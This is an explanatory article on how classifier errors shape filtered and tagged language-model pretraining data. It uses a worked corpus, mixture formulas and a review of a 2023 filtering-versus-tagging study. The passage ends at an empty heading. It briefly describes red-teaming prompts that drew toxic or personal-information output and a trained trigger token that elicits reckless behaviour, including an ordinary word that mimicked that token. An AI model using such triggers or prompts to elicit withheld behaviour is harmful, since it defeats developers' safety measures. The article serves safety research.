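# How classifier errors affect filtered and tagged pretraining data

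## Filtering, tagging and the two kinds of classifier error

Pretraining is the stage of building a large language model that uses most of the computing power and most of the text. The model processes documents as sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable, which reduces the prediction error, called the loss. This procedure treats all text alike, so a model trained on chemistry textbooks, forum insults and instructions for nerve agents gets better at predicting all three.

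A developer can try to correct this in the later training that turns the raw model into an assistant, or can change the pretraining text itself. Filtering removes the unwanted text from the pretraining data, or removes its contribution to training. Tagging keeps the text but attaches a special token to it, so that the model learns to associate different tokens with different kinds of text; many researchers call this conditional training. Both methods need a classifier, a program that sorts text into classes, to find the unwanted text, and classifiers make mistakes.

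Target content is the text a developer wants to remove or mark, and benign content is everything else. Several experiments use medical articles as target content to stand in for something dangerous.

### Why a machine does the labelling

FineWeb, a public collection of web text, holds about 15 trillion tokens (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond URLs*). At three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 80,000 years to read it.

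A strong language model could read a pretraining corpus faster than people could, but it would still be too expensive. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted to find text about weapons of mass destruction in the training data of the AI company Anthropic. They judged the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model. The usual workaround is to have a strong model label a sample, train a small model to reproduce those labels, and run the small model over the rest. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of web documents from 0 to 5 for safety risk and trained a small classifier on the ratings. They also ran a mid-sized language model with the same instructions and kept whichever score was higher. This catches more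 unsafe text, but it also flags safe text that either model wrongly rates as unsafe.

Word lists take even less compute. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project to keep dangerous biology out of models, used one as a first pass. In one version of its pipeline, a classifier then reviewed the documents the list had flagged. This second step can clear harmless documents that were flagged by mistake, but it can't catch harmful ones that the list missed.

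### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as positive. In the spam filter example in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, emails that score above the threshold go to the spam folder and the rest go to the inbox. For pretraining text, "positive" means that the classifier flagged the text as target content, which is unwanted. Each classification has four possible outcomes.

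| | Target content | Benign content |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier flags it** | Correct flag | False positive (wrongly flagged document) |
| **Classifier passes it** | False negative (missed document) | Correct pass |

Recall is the share of all target content that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged content that is target content. The contamination rate is the share of unflagged content that is target content. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more text, which increases both correct flags and false positives, according to an EPFL course page. This raises recall and usually lowers precision.

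Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is close to useless here because target content is often rare. In Google's example, a class makes up 1% of the data, so a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate even though it misses every instance of that class.

Some developers set a quota for how much text to remove instead of a score threshold. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) remove the documents that score highest for medical content until they have removed 20% of the corpus. The quota then determines the threshold. If less than 20% of the corpus is medical, some of the removed text must be non-medical, however good the classifier is.

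Nobody knows the true recall on a real corpus, because measuring it would take correct labels for all the text. Developers estimate it on a small labelled set, which can itself be hard to get. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they asked language models to write harmful and harmless ones. A classifier may do better or worse on real web pages than on these generated samples.

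Two classifiers with the same recall and precision can make different kinds of errors. Random errors are equally likely for every document in a class, while systematic errors are concentrated in particular kinds of text. For example, a toxicity classifier might miss nearly every insult that uses a euphemism, or flag harmless sentences because they are in a dialect. Random misses let through a reduced sample of the whole target domain, whereas systematic misses may let through entire parts of it.

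### How filtering works

In its basic form the procedure is short:

1. Score every document in the corpus.
2. Remove the documents on the wrong side of the threshold.
3. Fill the gap, so that the model still trains on the same amount of text.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the result.
5. Test it on target content and on benign content.

In the third step, Chen and colleagues filled the gap left by filtering by starting from a larger pool of documents, while *Deep Ignorance* let training run slightly past one full pass through the remaining data. A developer who repeats the remaining text also repeats whatever the classifier missed.

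Researchers often measure two losses. Forget loss is the prediction error on target text, which a developer who filters wants to be high. Retain loss is the prediction error on benign text, which should stay low. The benign text that matters most is usually the text closest in subject to the target, such as biology when the target is medicine, or ordinary chemistry when the target is chemical weapons, because a classifier confuses similar subjects more easily than unrelated ones.

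Filters can also act on single tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, do this in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each flagged token, so the model never sees the original. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) falls between filtering and tagging. It gives every token a hidden high-risk or low-risk label, which determines the loss applied to that token. In one version, training lowers the probability of clearly toxic tokens, so a false positive does more harm than under a plain filter, because the model learns to avoid a harmless word instead of merely not learning it.

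### How tagging works, and how it varies

Steering a model with tokens of this kind goes back to CTRL, a 2019 language model. Its developers put a code for each document's source at the top of the document, and users could then steer the output by choosing a code (*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, 2025).

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the idea to unwanted content. A classifier scores each sentence, or each line of computer code. Sentences on the acceptable side of the threshold get a "good" token in front of them, and the rest get a "bad" token. The model then trains on the whole corpus and learns what sort of text follows each token. To generate text, the developer prompts the trained model with the "good" token. In the experiments on toxic language, Korbak and colleagues also set the probability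 of both tokens to zero during generation, so that the model could not switch to "bad" partway through. They left a random 1% of sentences without a token to keep the model used to untagged text.

Other researchers have changed this recipe, and some of the changes alter what a mistaken label does.

Developers who tag unsafe text must also choose whether to tag benign text. Maini and colleagues insert a warning token into unsafe text only, and Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, do the same with hazardous sentences about biology. In this scheme, a hazardous sentence that the classifier misses stays unmarked, like the text the model processes when people use it. In a scheme with two tokens, the missed sentence follows a "good" token, which the developer will later use to prompt good behaviour. However, a developer using two tokens could give doubtful text neither of them, a middle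 option that isn't available when only flagged text is marked.

The size of the labelled unit also matters. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes a string at the head of each training example that gives its content type, language, domain and source. This works for properties of the whole document, but less well for a news story about a hospital with one paragraph on drug doses, where any single label is wrong for part of the text. Labels on sentences or words fit more closely, though a single sentence gives a classifier less context. The unit can also differ between two schemes that use the same classifier. Korbak and colleagues average the sentence scores when they filter, so one vicious sentence in a long, mild document may survive the filter but still get a "bad" token under tagging. Maini and colleagues insert their warning token at random positions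 through the flagged passage, up to 5% of its length, so that the warning also appears in the middle of the passage.

Training setups also differ in whether the model only reads the token or also learns to predict it, which depends on whether the token counts toward the loss. Fan and colleagues, who study labels for web pages rather than safety, leave the label out of the loss when it comes before the document and include it when it comes after, so that the model learns to predict it from the text. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, the model predicts its labels for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens of training and only reads them after that. Lee and colleagues keep their token out of the loss throughout, so that the model never learns to produce it.

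Maini and colleagues want the model to predict the warning token, because they use the prediction during generation. A search procedure checks how probable the token is immediately after each candidate continuation and discards the half of the candidates where it is most probable. The model is effectively a second classifier, trained on the first one's labels. If the first classifier kept flagging harmless text in some dialect, the model will tend to assign the warning token a high probability there too, and the search will discard more continuations in that dialect. When the model only reads the token, a wrong label has a narrower effect, because it changes which text the model associates with the token but doesn't train the model as a classifier.

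### Two goals

Developers filter or tag data to achieve either knowledge absence or behavioural control. Knowledge absence means the model lacks the target knowledge, so neither prompting nor light fine-tuning (a short round of further training) brings it out. Behavioural control means the model does not produce target content in ordinary use, whether or not it has that knowledge.

Weapons knowledge is the standard example of material to filter out. Chen and colleagues worry that a model could give someone with basic technical training real help in building a chemical or biological weapon. They object to using conditional training here because the model still learns the harmful material, and a clever prompt might extract it. The concern is greater for models with public parameters, since anyone can fine-tune them.

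Toxic language is an example of the second goal. The developer wants the model not to insult people, but few people mind if it knows what an insult is, and a model that helps to moderate a forum needs to know. Korbak and colleagues accordingly want the model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it. Forget loss is a poor measure of success here, because a tagged model should predict toxic text well when the "bad" token precedes it.

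The subject doesn't determine which goal applies. Lee and colleagues pursue behavioural control for hazardous biology, arguing that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answer it is withholding. They assume that the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls who can insert the token. Without that assumption, the argument for leaving the knowledge in the model is much weaker.

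### When the target is spread through everything

Weapons biology and insults at least look like something that a classifier could find. Some proposals concern knowledge with no clear edges.

Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue for more work on AI systems that do not model people. Suppose a system designs a transit network and a human committee checks the plan. If the system knows a lot about what people approve of, the plan looking good is weaker evidence that it is good. The system would also be better able to manipulate the committee. They don't propose a text filter, but a filter would struggle with one of the difficulties they list, which is that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer. Web text carries far more, since people wrote most of it, for other people, mostly about things people care about. Flagging every trace of this information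 would therefore remove the whole corpus, but a classifier that flagged only psychology textbooks would miss nearly all of the information.

A model's knowledge about itself is a milder case. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes removing text that would teach a model how it works and how its developers test it for deception. The essay guesses that dropping two discussion forums and the machine-learning papers would remove about 80% of this material, and expects a fair number of documents to slip past anyway. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) searched much more broadly because they were studying whether stories and articles about malicious AI make a model behave worse. Their word list covered general discussion of AI as well as hostile machines from fiction, and it flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. That figure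 includes the list's false positives and leaves out its misses, so it isn't the true share of writing about AI, but it does suggest that such writing appears well beyond a few specialist websites.

Suppose a classifier fails to flag a page on making a nerve agent and wrongly flags a harmless page on pesticides. These two errors affect the resulting model differently depending on whether the developer filters or tags the data.

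## A worked corpus: where each misclassified document goes

Both pages are in a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 (1%) are target content and 990,000 are benign. The classifier has a recall of 90%, so it flags 9,000 target documents and misses 1,000, including the page on nerve agents. It also flags 2% of the benign documents, or 19,800, including the page on pesticides.

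The 2% is the false positive rate, the share of benign documents that the classifier flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged documents that are benign, which is far higher. The classifier flags 28,800 documents, of which only 9,000 are target content, so precision is about 31%. It passes 971,200 documents, of which 1,000 are target content, so the contamination rate is about 0.10%.

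| Group | Documents | Under filtering | Under tagging with two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, flagged | 9,000 | The model never reads them | The model reads them after "bad" |
| Target, missed | 1,000 | The model reads them | The model reads them after "good" |
| Benign, wrongly flagged | 19,800 | The model never reads them | The model reads them after "bad" |
| Benign, passed | 970,200 | The model reads them | The model reads them after "good" |

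Both rates follow from three numbers: the prevalence π (the share of target content in the whole corpus), the recall r and the false positive rate f.

contamination rate c = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

precision p = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

In the whole corpus, the odds that a document is target content are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by r/f, which is 45, giving odds of 45 to 99, or a probability of 31%. A pass multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f), which is about 0.1. A flag from this classifier is strong evidence, but a flagged document is still probably benign because target content is so rare in the corpus.

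For the same reason, a precision measured on one set of documents doesn't carry over to another. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, which had a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%. On the worked corpus, that combination would require a false positive rate of about 1.3%. If target content were ten times rarer, a classifier with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 7%.

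### What each group does to the model

The two schemes differ most in how they treat the 9,000 correctly flagged documents. Filtering removes them, while tagging trains the model on all of them, so the model gets better at predicting them, at least after the "bad" token. If the goal is for the model to lack the knowledge in the target documents, a better classifier wouldn't help tagging, because even a perfect one would leave all 10,000 of them in training.

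The 1,000 missed documents reach the model in both schemes, as ordinary training text under filtering and after "good" under tagging.

Filtering also removes the 19,800 wrongly flagged documents. If they are a random 2% of the benign text, the developer can replace them with similar text and lose very little. But if they all come from a set of 50,000 documents on ordinary chemistry and biology, the model loses about 40% of that material, and adding general web text won't restore it. Tagging keeps the 19,800 documents, so the model can still learn the chemistry, but it learns that this material tends to follow the "bad" token. How much of the chemistry it can use after the "good" token depends on how well it transfers knowledge from one token to the other.

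If the developer replaces the 28,800 removed documents with new ones that have passed the same classifier, the replacements will add about 30 documents of target content.

### Two models that should write the same text

Let B stand for the distribution of benign text and T for the distribution of target text. Assume for now that errors are random, so that missed documents are a fair sample of T and wrongly flagged documents are a fair sample of B. Then:

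filtered corpus = (1 − c)B + cT

text under "good" = (1 − c)B + cT

text under "bad" = (1 − p)B + pT

*Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version, that for any number of classes, the data under an unreliable label is a mixture of the true classes, each weighted by its share of the examples with that label.

The first two formulas are identical, so a model that fitted its training data perfectly would write the same text whether the developer filtered the corpus or tagged it and prompted with "good". In either case, it would start a target document about once in 970 attempts. Any difference between filtering and tagging in practice has to come from what else the model has learned or from real models' imperfect fit to their training data.

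The first of these is clear from the counts, since the filtered model has trained on 1,000 target documents and the tagged model on 10,000. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers some evidence about text that a model has learned under a label, though from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. It describes models that learned to give reckless answers under a special token. Without the token, the fine-tuned models favoured the reckless answer less than the original models did, by 12 to 75 nats. (Nats measure probability ratios on a logarithmic scale, and 12 nats is a factor of about 160,000.) Adding the token raised the preference by 32 to 72 nats. The behaviour had become tied to the token, and anyone who could use the token could still elicit it.

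How the developer makes the token also matters. In a control version, the token reused the fixed internal representation of the word "thing". On two of the models, typing "thing" then brought back nearly as much dangerous behaviour as the token itself. With a token trained for the purpose, typing variants of the word had no such effect. Keeping the "bad" token secret therefore gives some protection, but an ordinary string may have the same effect as the token if the model hasn't learned to treat the token as distinct.

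If the model fits the tagged corpus imperfectly, it could write more or less target text after "good" than the formula predicts. Nine out of ten target documents in the corpus follow "bad", so a model that learns this broad pattern may treat the 1,000 under "good" as exceptions and write less. However, the model uses the same parameters after both tokens, so training on the 9,000 target documents under "bad" may lead it to write more target text after "good" as well. Neither effect applies to the filtered model, because it doesn't train on those 9,000 documents.

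The contamination rate describes what the model writes without a prompt, but users usually supply one. Suppose a prompt is 1,000 times as likely to open a target document as a benign one. For a perfectly fitted model trained on the unfiltered, untagged corpus, the odds of a target continuation are 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. Filtering, or putting the "good" tag before the prompt, divides those odds by about ten, which makes them about even. If the prompt is 100,000 times as likely to open a target document, the probability is 99.9% for the original corpus and 99% with filtering or the "good" tag, so a specific enough prompt easily offsets the classifier's effect.

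A real filtered model may still continue such a prompt badly, because 1,000 documents may not have taught it enough. A tagged model has trained on ten times as much material. In practice, this is how the two models differ, and the mixture formulas can't be used to determine how large the difference is.

### Why "bad" is the blurrier tag

Of the text tagged "good", 99.9% is what the developer meant the token to mark, compared with 31% of the text tagged "bad". The share of text that doesn't belong is about 670 times as large under "bad" because the classifier makes 20 times as many false positives as misses, and the text tagged "bad" is 1/34 the size of the text tagged "good".

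So a model prompted with "bad" would write benign text more than two-thirds of the time. This matters even though no developer wants to use "bad" to generate anything, because tagging relies on the contrast between the text under each token, and here that contrast is between benign text and mostly benign text. A method that uses the model's own prediction of a warning token, as Maini and colleagues' search does, depends directly on this contrast.

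The imbalance arises because target content is rare. With the same classifier, the two tokens would be equally impure, at about 4.5% each, if target content made up 32% of the corpus. If it made up half, about 9% of the text marked "good" would be target content and only 2% of the text marked "bad" would be benign. Target content could be nearly that common for a developer marking mildly rude language on a forum, but not for one marking weapons biology.

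Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold, so that recall rises to 98% and the false positive rate to 8%.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 98% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 8% |
| Target documents flagged | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Target documents missed | 1,000 | 200 |
| Benign documents wrongly flagged | 19,800 | 79,200 |
| Contamination rate | 0.10% | 0.02% |
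| Precision | 31% | 11% |

The developer has caught 800 more target documents and wrongly flagged 59,400 more benign ones, or about 74 benign documents for each extra target document. Filtering now removes 8% of the benign text instead of 2%, which a developer aiming for knowledge absence might well accept. Rathi and Radford found that a weak classifier could make a good filter if they moved its threshold to very high recall and used a larger model.

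The tradeoff is different with tagging because the developer loses no text. Contamination in "good" falls by a factor of five, but "good" was already 99.9% clean, and the benign share of "bad" rises from 69% to 89%. This could be a bad tradeoff if training depends on the contrast between the tokens, but experiments are needed to tell whether it is one in practice.

### Whether a fact survives filtering

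Counting missed documents understates how much knowledge gets through the filter, because important facts usually appear more than once. Suppose 20 target documents give the temperature at which a reaction runs. Filtering removes this fact only if the classifier flags all 20.

A filter eliminates a fact that appears in 20 documents only if it catches all 20. If misses are independent, the chance of that is r²⁰, where r is the filter's recall. At 90% recall, the chance is about 12%, so the fact survives about 88% of the time. At 98% recall, it survives about 33% of the time. Getting survival down to 5% would require 99.7% recall.

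Classifier errors on web text are not independent, because many pages are nearly identical. *CuraWeb* (2026), a project on selecting web text for pretraining, found groups of pages that share a template and differ only in a few values, with up to hundreds of thousands of documents in a group. It also found copies of the same page, collected at different times, that its first stage of duplicate removal had missed. A classifier that misses one of these pages will very probably miss the others like it.

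In the extreme case, the 20 documents are near-copies and the classifier gives all of them the same label. The fact now survives only 10% of the time at 90% recall and 2% at 98%, but when it does, all 20 copies remain. If the documents form four groups of five near-copies, the fact survives 34% of the time at 90% recall and 8% at 98%.

It helps to spread this over the whole corpus. Imagine that the 10,000 target documents contain 500 facts, each in its own 20 documents.

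| Recall | Misses | Facts that survive | Copies per surviving fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Independent | 439 | 2.3 |
| 90% | All 20 copies together | 50 | 20 |
| 98% | Independent | 166 | 1.2 |
| 98% | All 20 copies together | 10 | 20 |

At each recall, both rows have the same number of missed documents. When the misses are independent, a few copies of nearly every fact stay in the data, whereas correlated misses leave all the copies of a few facts. Which is worse depends on how many copies of a fact a model needs to learn it.

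Having more copies of a fact in the training data helps a model learn it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) showed, across several collections of questions, that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many relevant documents it trained on. For *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched the 97 million training documents of a family of small open models for the answers to quiz questions. Models with around 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate when at least 51 documents contained the answer as when one to five did. When the search found no document with the answer, one of these models was right at most 1.5% of the time. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, recalled almost nothing, however often the answer appeared.

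Frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns and retains, though. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model as it trained on Wikipedia and found that the model learned some facts that had appeared one to ten times and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times.

A model may also learn almost nothing from a kind of document until its share of the training data passes a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies until they made up about 30% of the mixture. At 20%, it still failed to memorise them after about 3,000 exposures to each. The researchers attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which goes to whatever reduces the loss most, so the model may not learn rare material at all.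 The threshold is lower for larger models because they have capacity for rarer material.

One of their remedies was to discard some of the biographies at random so that the remaining ones appeared more often, and this made the models memorise more in total. Correlated classifier misses have roughly the same effect, since they leave fewer facts with more copies of each. I therefore take little comfort from the low survival rates in the correlated rows of the table. The 50 facts with 20 copies each may be easier to learn than the 439 with two or three.

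This may be worse for larger models. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), as models grow, they increasingly respond to documents with the same meaning as if they were exact duplicates, while smaller models respond more to shared wording. If 20 paraphrases of a recipe all escape the classifier, they may therefore affect a large model much as 20 copies of one recipe would.

Tagging keeps all 20 documents in the corpus, so this calculation doesn't apply in the same way. On average, 18 follow the "bad" token and two follow "good". A false negative changes which token the fact follows, but the fact is in the training data either way.

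### Random and systematic errors

The mixture formulas assumed random errors. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the current definitions of several kinds of label noise. Symmetric noise flips every label with the same probability. Class-conditional noise has a separate probability for each true class, such as 10% for target content and 2% for benign content in the worked corpus. With instance-dependent noise, the probability also varies between documents in the same class.

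Symmetric noise is convenient for experiments. Rathi and Radford used it when they deliberately flipped labels, and they found that filtering became substantially worse. But symmetric noise sharply lowers precision when the target content is rare. Flipping 10% of the labels in the worked corpus would miss the same 1,000 target documents but wrongly flag 99,000 benign ones, lowering precision to 8%.

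A real classifier is a fixed function of the text, so it isn't random in any of these senses. The same document gets the same score every time, and similar documents get similar scores. At best, its mistakes are unrelated to anything a language model could learn to recognise.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) tested that hope in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, using Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabelled. They trained a network on half of the images and measured how well it predicted the unreliable labels of the rest. If the mistakes had been random within each class, no network could have predicted them, and the error rate should have been at least about 38%. It was actually 16%, so the network had learned to predict both the correct labels and the mistakes. In further tests with synthetic noise, networks fit instance-dependent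 mistakes more easily than random ones.

Return to the insults, and suppose that the 1,000 missed documents are exactly those that use euphemisms. Recall is still 90% and the contamination rate is still 0.10%. But the formulas now need the particular parts of B and T that ended up on each side:

text under "good" = (1 − c)(benign text that passed) + c(target text that passed)

text under "bad" = (1 − p)(benign text that the classifier flagged) + p(target text that the classifier flagged)

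The filtered corpus still matches the text under "good", but what a model can learn from the tokens has changed. With random misses, 90% of euphemistic insults follow "bad", and a model can learn from the majority. With this systematic gap, all of them follow "good", and nothing in the data suggests that the developer would object to them. More data from the same classifier wouldn't help, because "good" only marks the text that the classifier passes.

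False positives can distort "bad" in the same way. If all 19,800 false positives come from the corpus's 25,000 documents in some dialect, then 79% of the dialect documents follow the "bad" token and make up most of the text under it. Prompting with "good" will steer the model away from the dialect more reliably than from euphemistic insults. Filtering with the same classifier would remove 79% of the dialect documents from the training data.

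Text-quality filters, which many developers use, are a well-documented case. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. Three classifiers that are supposed to measure educational value all gave the rewritten versions higher scores. The best-known classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on the five-point scale, with increases in all 26 subject areas tested. Rewriting moved roughly 5% to 7% of the documents across the usual threshold, depending on the classifier.

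The classifiers seem to have learned some of this from the model that labelled their training data. Human readers scored 100 of the documents using the instructions given to the labelling model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents where the rewriting made a big difference, so the gap is probably smaller for other documents. Still, if a developer turned these scores into tags, the "educational" tag would partly indicate that a document reads like an encyclopedia.

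A classifier with the wrong concept can still be useful. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that filters of this kind reliably improve models. They seem to work mainly by removing the worst material. The improvement does not come from keeping text that resembles the high-quality examples the classifier learned from. The mismatch is more troubling for harmful content, because the classifier may lack the part of the concept that the developer cares about most.

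### Recovering the clean text from known error rates

If errors really are random, a developer can in principle undo them. Write G for the distribution of text under "good" and D for the text under "bad". The two mixture formulas are then two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is:

B = (pG − cD) / (p − c)

T = [(1 − c)D − (1 − p)G] / (p − c)

*Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) uses the same pair of mixtures. Its method requires p to be greater than c, meaning that flagged text must contain a larger share of target content than passed text, a condition that even a poor classifier meets.

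In the worked corpus, T = 3.2D − 2.2G, so any error in the model's estimate of D is multiplied by 3.2. At the lower threshold, T = 9.1D − 8.1G, and the error is multiplied by 9.1. Recovering the benign distribution takes almost no correction, because B = 1.003G − 0.003D. That small correction would still matter after a revealing prompt, when even a 0.1% share of target documents can dominate the continuation.

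*Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues, 2018) proves more than this for image generators. It studies generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. A conditional GAN produces an image of whatever class the user requests. If some training labels are wrong, a conditional GAN trained in the ordinary way learns the mixture of classes under each label, so a request for a 7 sometimes yields a 1.

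The remedy uses the confusion matrix C, a table of how often each true class receives each label. For the worked corpus, the row for benign text is 98% benign and 2% target, and the row for target text is 10% benign and 90% target. Before the second network compares a generated image with the real data, the method corrupts the generated image's label at the rates in C. The generator can then match the real data, with its unreliable labels, only by producing images that truly belong to the requested class.

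They proved that this works when C is known and invertible. If the model's output with corrupted labels is within some distance of the unreliable data, its output before corruption is within a fixed multiple of that distance from the clean data. The multiple is a norm of the inverse of C, so it grows as the labels become less informative, and it is infinite if two classes receive labels in the same proportions. They also proved a version for finite samples, with conditions on the design of the second network. On handwritten digits with half the labels wrong, the method produced the requested digit 99.4% of the time.

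The multiple for the worked corpus is only about 1.23, or 1.18 at the lower threshold, so the corpus looks easy by this measure. But the guarantee covers all the text and labels together, and only 1% of that is target content, so a total error of 1% would be compatible with getting the target distribution completely wrong. The benign distribution is much better protected, and it is the one a developer wants for behavioural control.

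Kaneko, Ushiku and Harada also built a model of the label errors into a GAN in *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise from it, needed a new method. Na and colleagues showed that the mixture weights for these models must depend on the particular image and on how much noise remains. Training reaches the clean distribution if the weights are right and the matrix is invertible, but provably does not if the weights are fixed.

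Similarly, in text, each new word changes the odds that a document is target content, so a correction to a language model's predictions would need weights that change at every token. To calculate those weights, the developer would need a reliable estimate of whether each partial document is target content, given its label. That would require a better classifier than the one that made the mistakes, and a developer who had one could use it to relabel the corpus.

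The error rates are also hard to estimate. Finding 100 missed documents by checking a random sample of the passed text would take about 97,000 expert judgements in the worked corpus, and about 455,000 at the lower threshold. Some methods estimate the rates without clean labels. Thekumparampil and colleagues' method nearly matched the original on digits. On a harder set of photographs, it learned the right error rates but attached them to the wrong classes, until they started it from a matrix that assumed most labels were correct. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives conditions under which such estimates are possible. Labels must be mostly correct, and neither class may be a mixture that contains the other.

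The most serious obstacle is that these results assume errors are random within each class. *DELTA* (2025), a later method for diffusion models, still makes that assumption for mislabelled data. Na and colleagues' results suggest that their method helps less when the assumption fails. They trained a classifier on the generated images and measured its accuracy on real ones. Their method raised accuracy from 47% to 62% on a standard set of small photographs in which they had flipped 40% of the labels at random. It raised accuracy from 46.5% to 47.8% on Clothing1M, where the mistakes come from the web and Chen, Ye and colleagues had ruled out random errors. The datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

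Even without a correction, a model trained on wrong labels can still generate good output. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained diffusion models on images with up to half the labels wrong. The share of generated images that matched the requested class fell from 94% to 41%, while a standard measure of image quality stayed fairly stable. If tagged text behaves similarly, a model trained on many wrongly tagged documents would write good prose but respond only weakly to the choice of tag, and ordinary measures of text quality would not reveal the problem.

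## The 2023 comparison of filtering and tagging from the same scores

In their 2023 paper testing "good" and "bad" tokens, Korbak and colleagues also compared tagging with filtering, using the same scores for both. Their models were tiny by current standards. Each had 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. For each task, they also trained an ordinary model on the same text with nothing removed or tagged.

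The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. The first two used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, and the third used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

Each task had its own scorer. Detoxify, a neural network trained on human-rated online comments, estimates the probability that a text is toxic. Because those comments were short, Korbak and colleagues ran it on one sentence at a time. Scrubadub counts personal details per character. It uses fixed patterns to find email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and a learned model to find the names of people, places and organisations. The third scorer, pycodestyle, checks each line of code against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, and counts violations per character.

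The two schemes used different thresholds on these scores:

| Task | Tagging: a sentence or line gets "good" if | Filtering: a document stays if |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | its toxicity probability is at most 0.056% | the average over its sentences is below 0.078% |
| Personal information | the scorer finds nothing in it | the average is below about one item per 3,500 characters |
| Python style | the scorer finds no violation in it | the average is below about one violation per 420 characters |

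Korbak and colleagues measured misbehaviour by averaging the scores of 4,096 samples from each model, each up to 128 tokens long and generated without a prompt. The tagged model started each sample from the "good" token. On the two prose tasks, they then blocked it from generating "good" or "bad" tokens, so only the first sentence of a sample directly followed "good". For code they blocked only "bad", so the model could write a new "good" before each line. They deleted these tokens afterwards.

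### Results

Tagging did best on toxicity and personal information, with filtering second on both, but filtering beat tagging on Python style. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the tagged one, about 92% lower. Both methods' scores were still falling when training ended.

The tagged model's score of 0.0011 is about twice the highest score that a "good" sentence could have in the training data. If a model had learned the "good" text perfectly, each sentence it generated should have scored below that limit. Some of the excess may come from the later sentences in each sample, which had no token of their own, and some from Detoxify scoring each sample as a whole.

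The main measure of capability was the KL divergence from GPT-3, or how much the small model's predictions differ from those of the much larger GPT-3. For Python, the comparison was with Codex, a code model. On the toxicity task, tagging did best on this measure among the methods that used scores. On the other two tasks, filtering had the largest penalty of any method. The measure is a little unfair to every model that avoids certain content, because GPT-3 trained on ordinary text and writes names and insults at ordinary rates.

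Other tests showed smaller differences. After fine-tuning on eight language-understanding tasks, the toxicity models averaged 72.1 (ordinary), 71.4 (tagged) and 71.0 (filtered), and the personal-information models averaged 72.1, 72.5 and 71.4. Repeated fine-tuning runs varied by roughly half a point to a point, so only the toxicity results weakly suggest that filtering did worse than ordinary training. In those results, the tagged model scored only 0.4 points higher than the filtered one. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the tagged models did slightly better than the ordinary ones and the filtered models did worse. On programming problems, filtering was the only method to match the ordinary model when each model had 100 attempts at a problem.

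Korbak and colleagues also had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts designed to provoke bad output. Over ten rounds, they gave it examples of the prompts that had worked best so far, and it wrote more like them. Tagging and filtering generally protected best against these prompts, and on toxicity and personal information the tagged model's average score after ten rounds was up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. But every model's score kept rising from round to round, with no sign of levelling off.

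Tagging does less well when the comparison uses only the single worst prompt found for each model. On toxicity, the worst prompt for the tagged model produced an average score of 0.16, against 0.96 for the ordinary model. But the tagged model did worse on personal information, where a list of made-up email addresses led it to produce about one personal detail every 17 characters, while the worst prompt for the ordinary model produced one every 28. This looks like the effect in the worked corpus, where a specific enough prompt overwhelms the "good" tag. However, a single prompt from a random search is weak evidence, and the ordinary model might have done just as badly with the same list.

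### The same scores gave different labels

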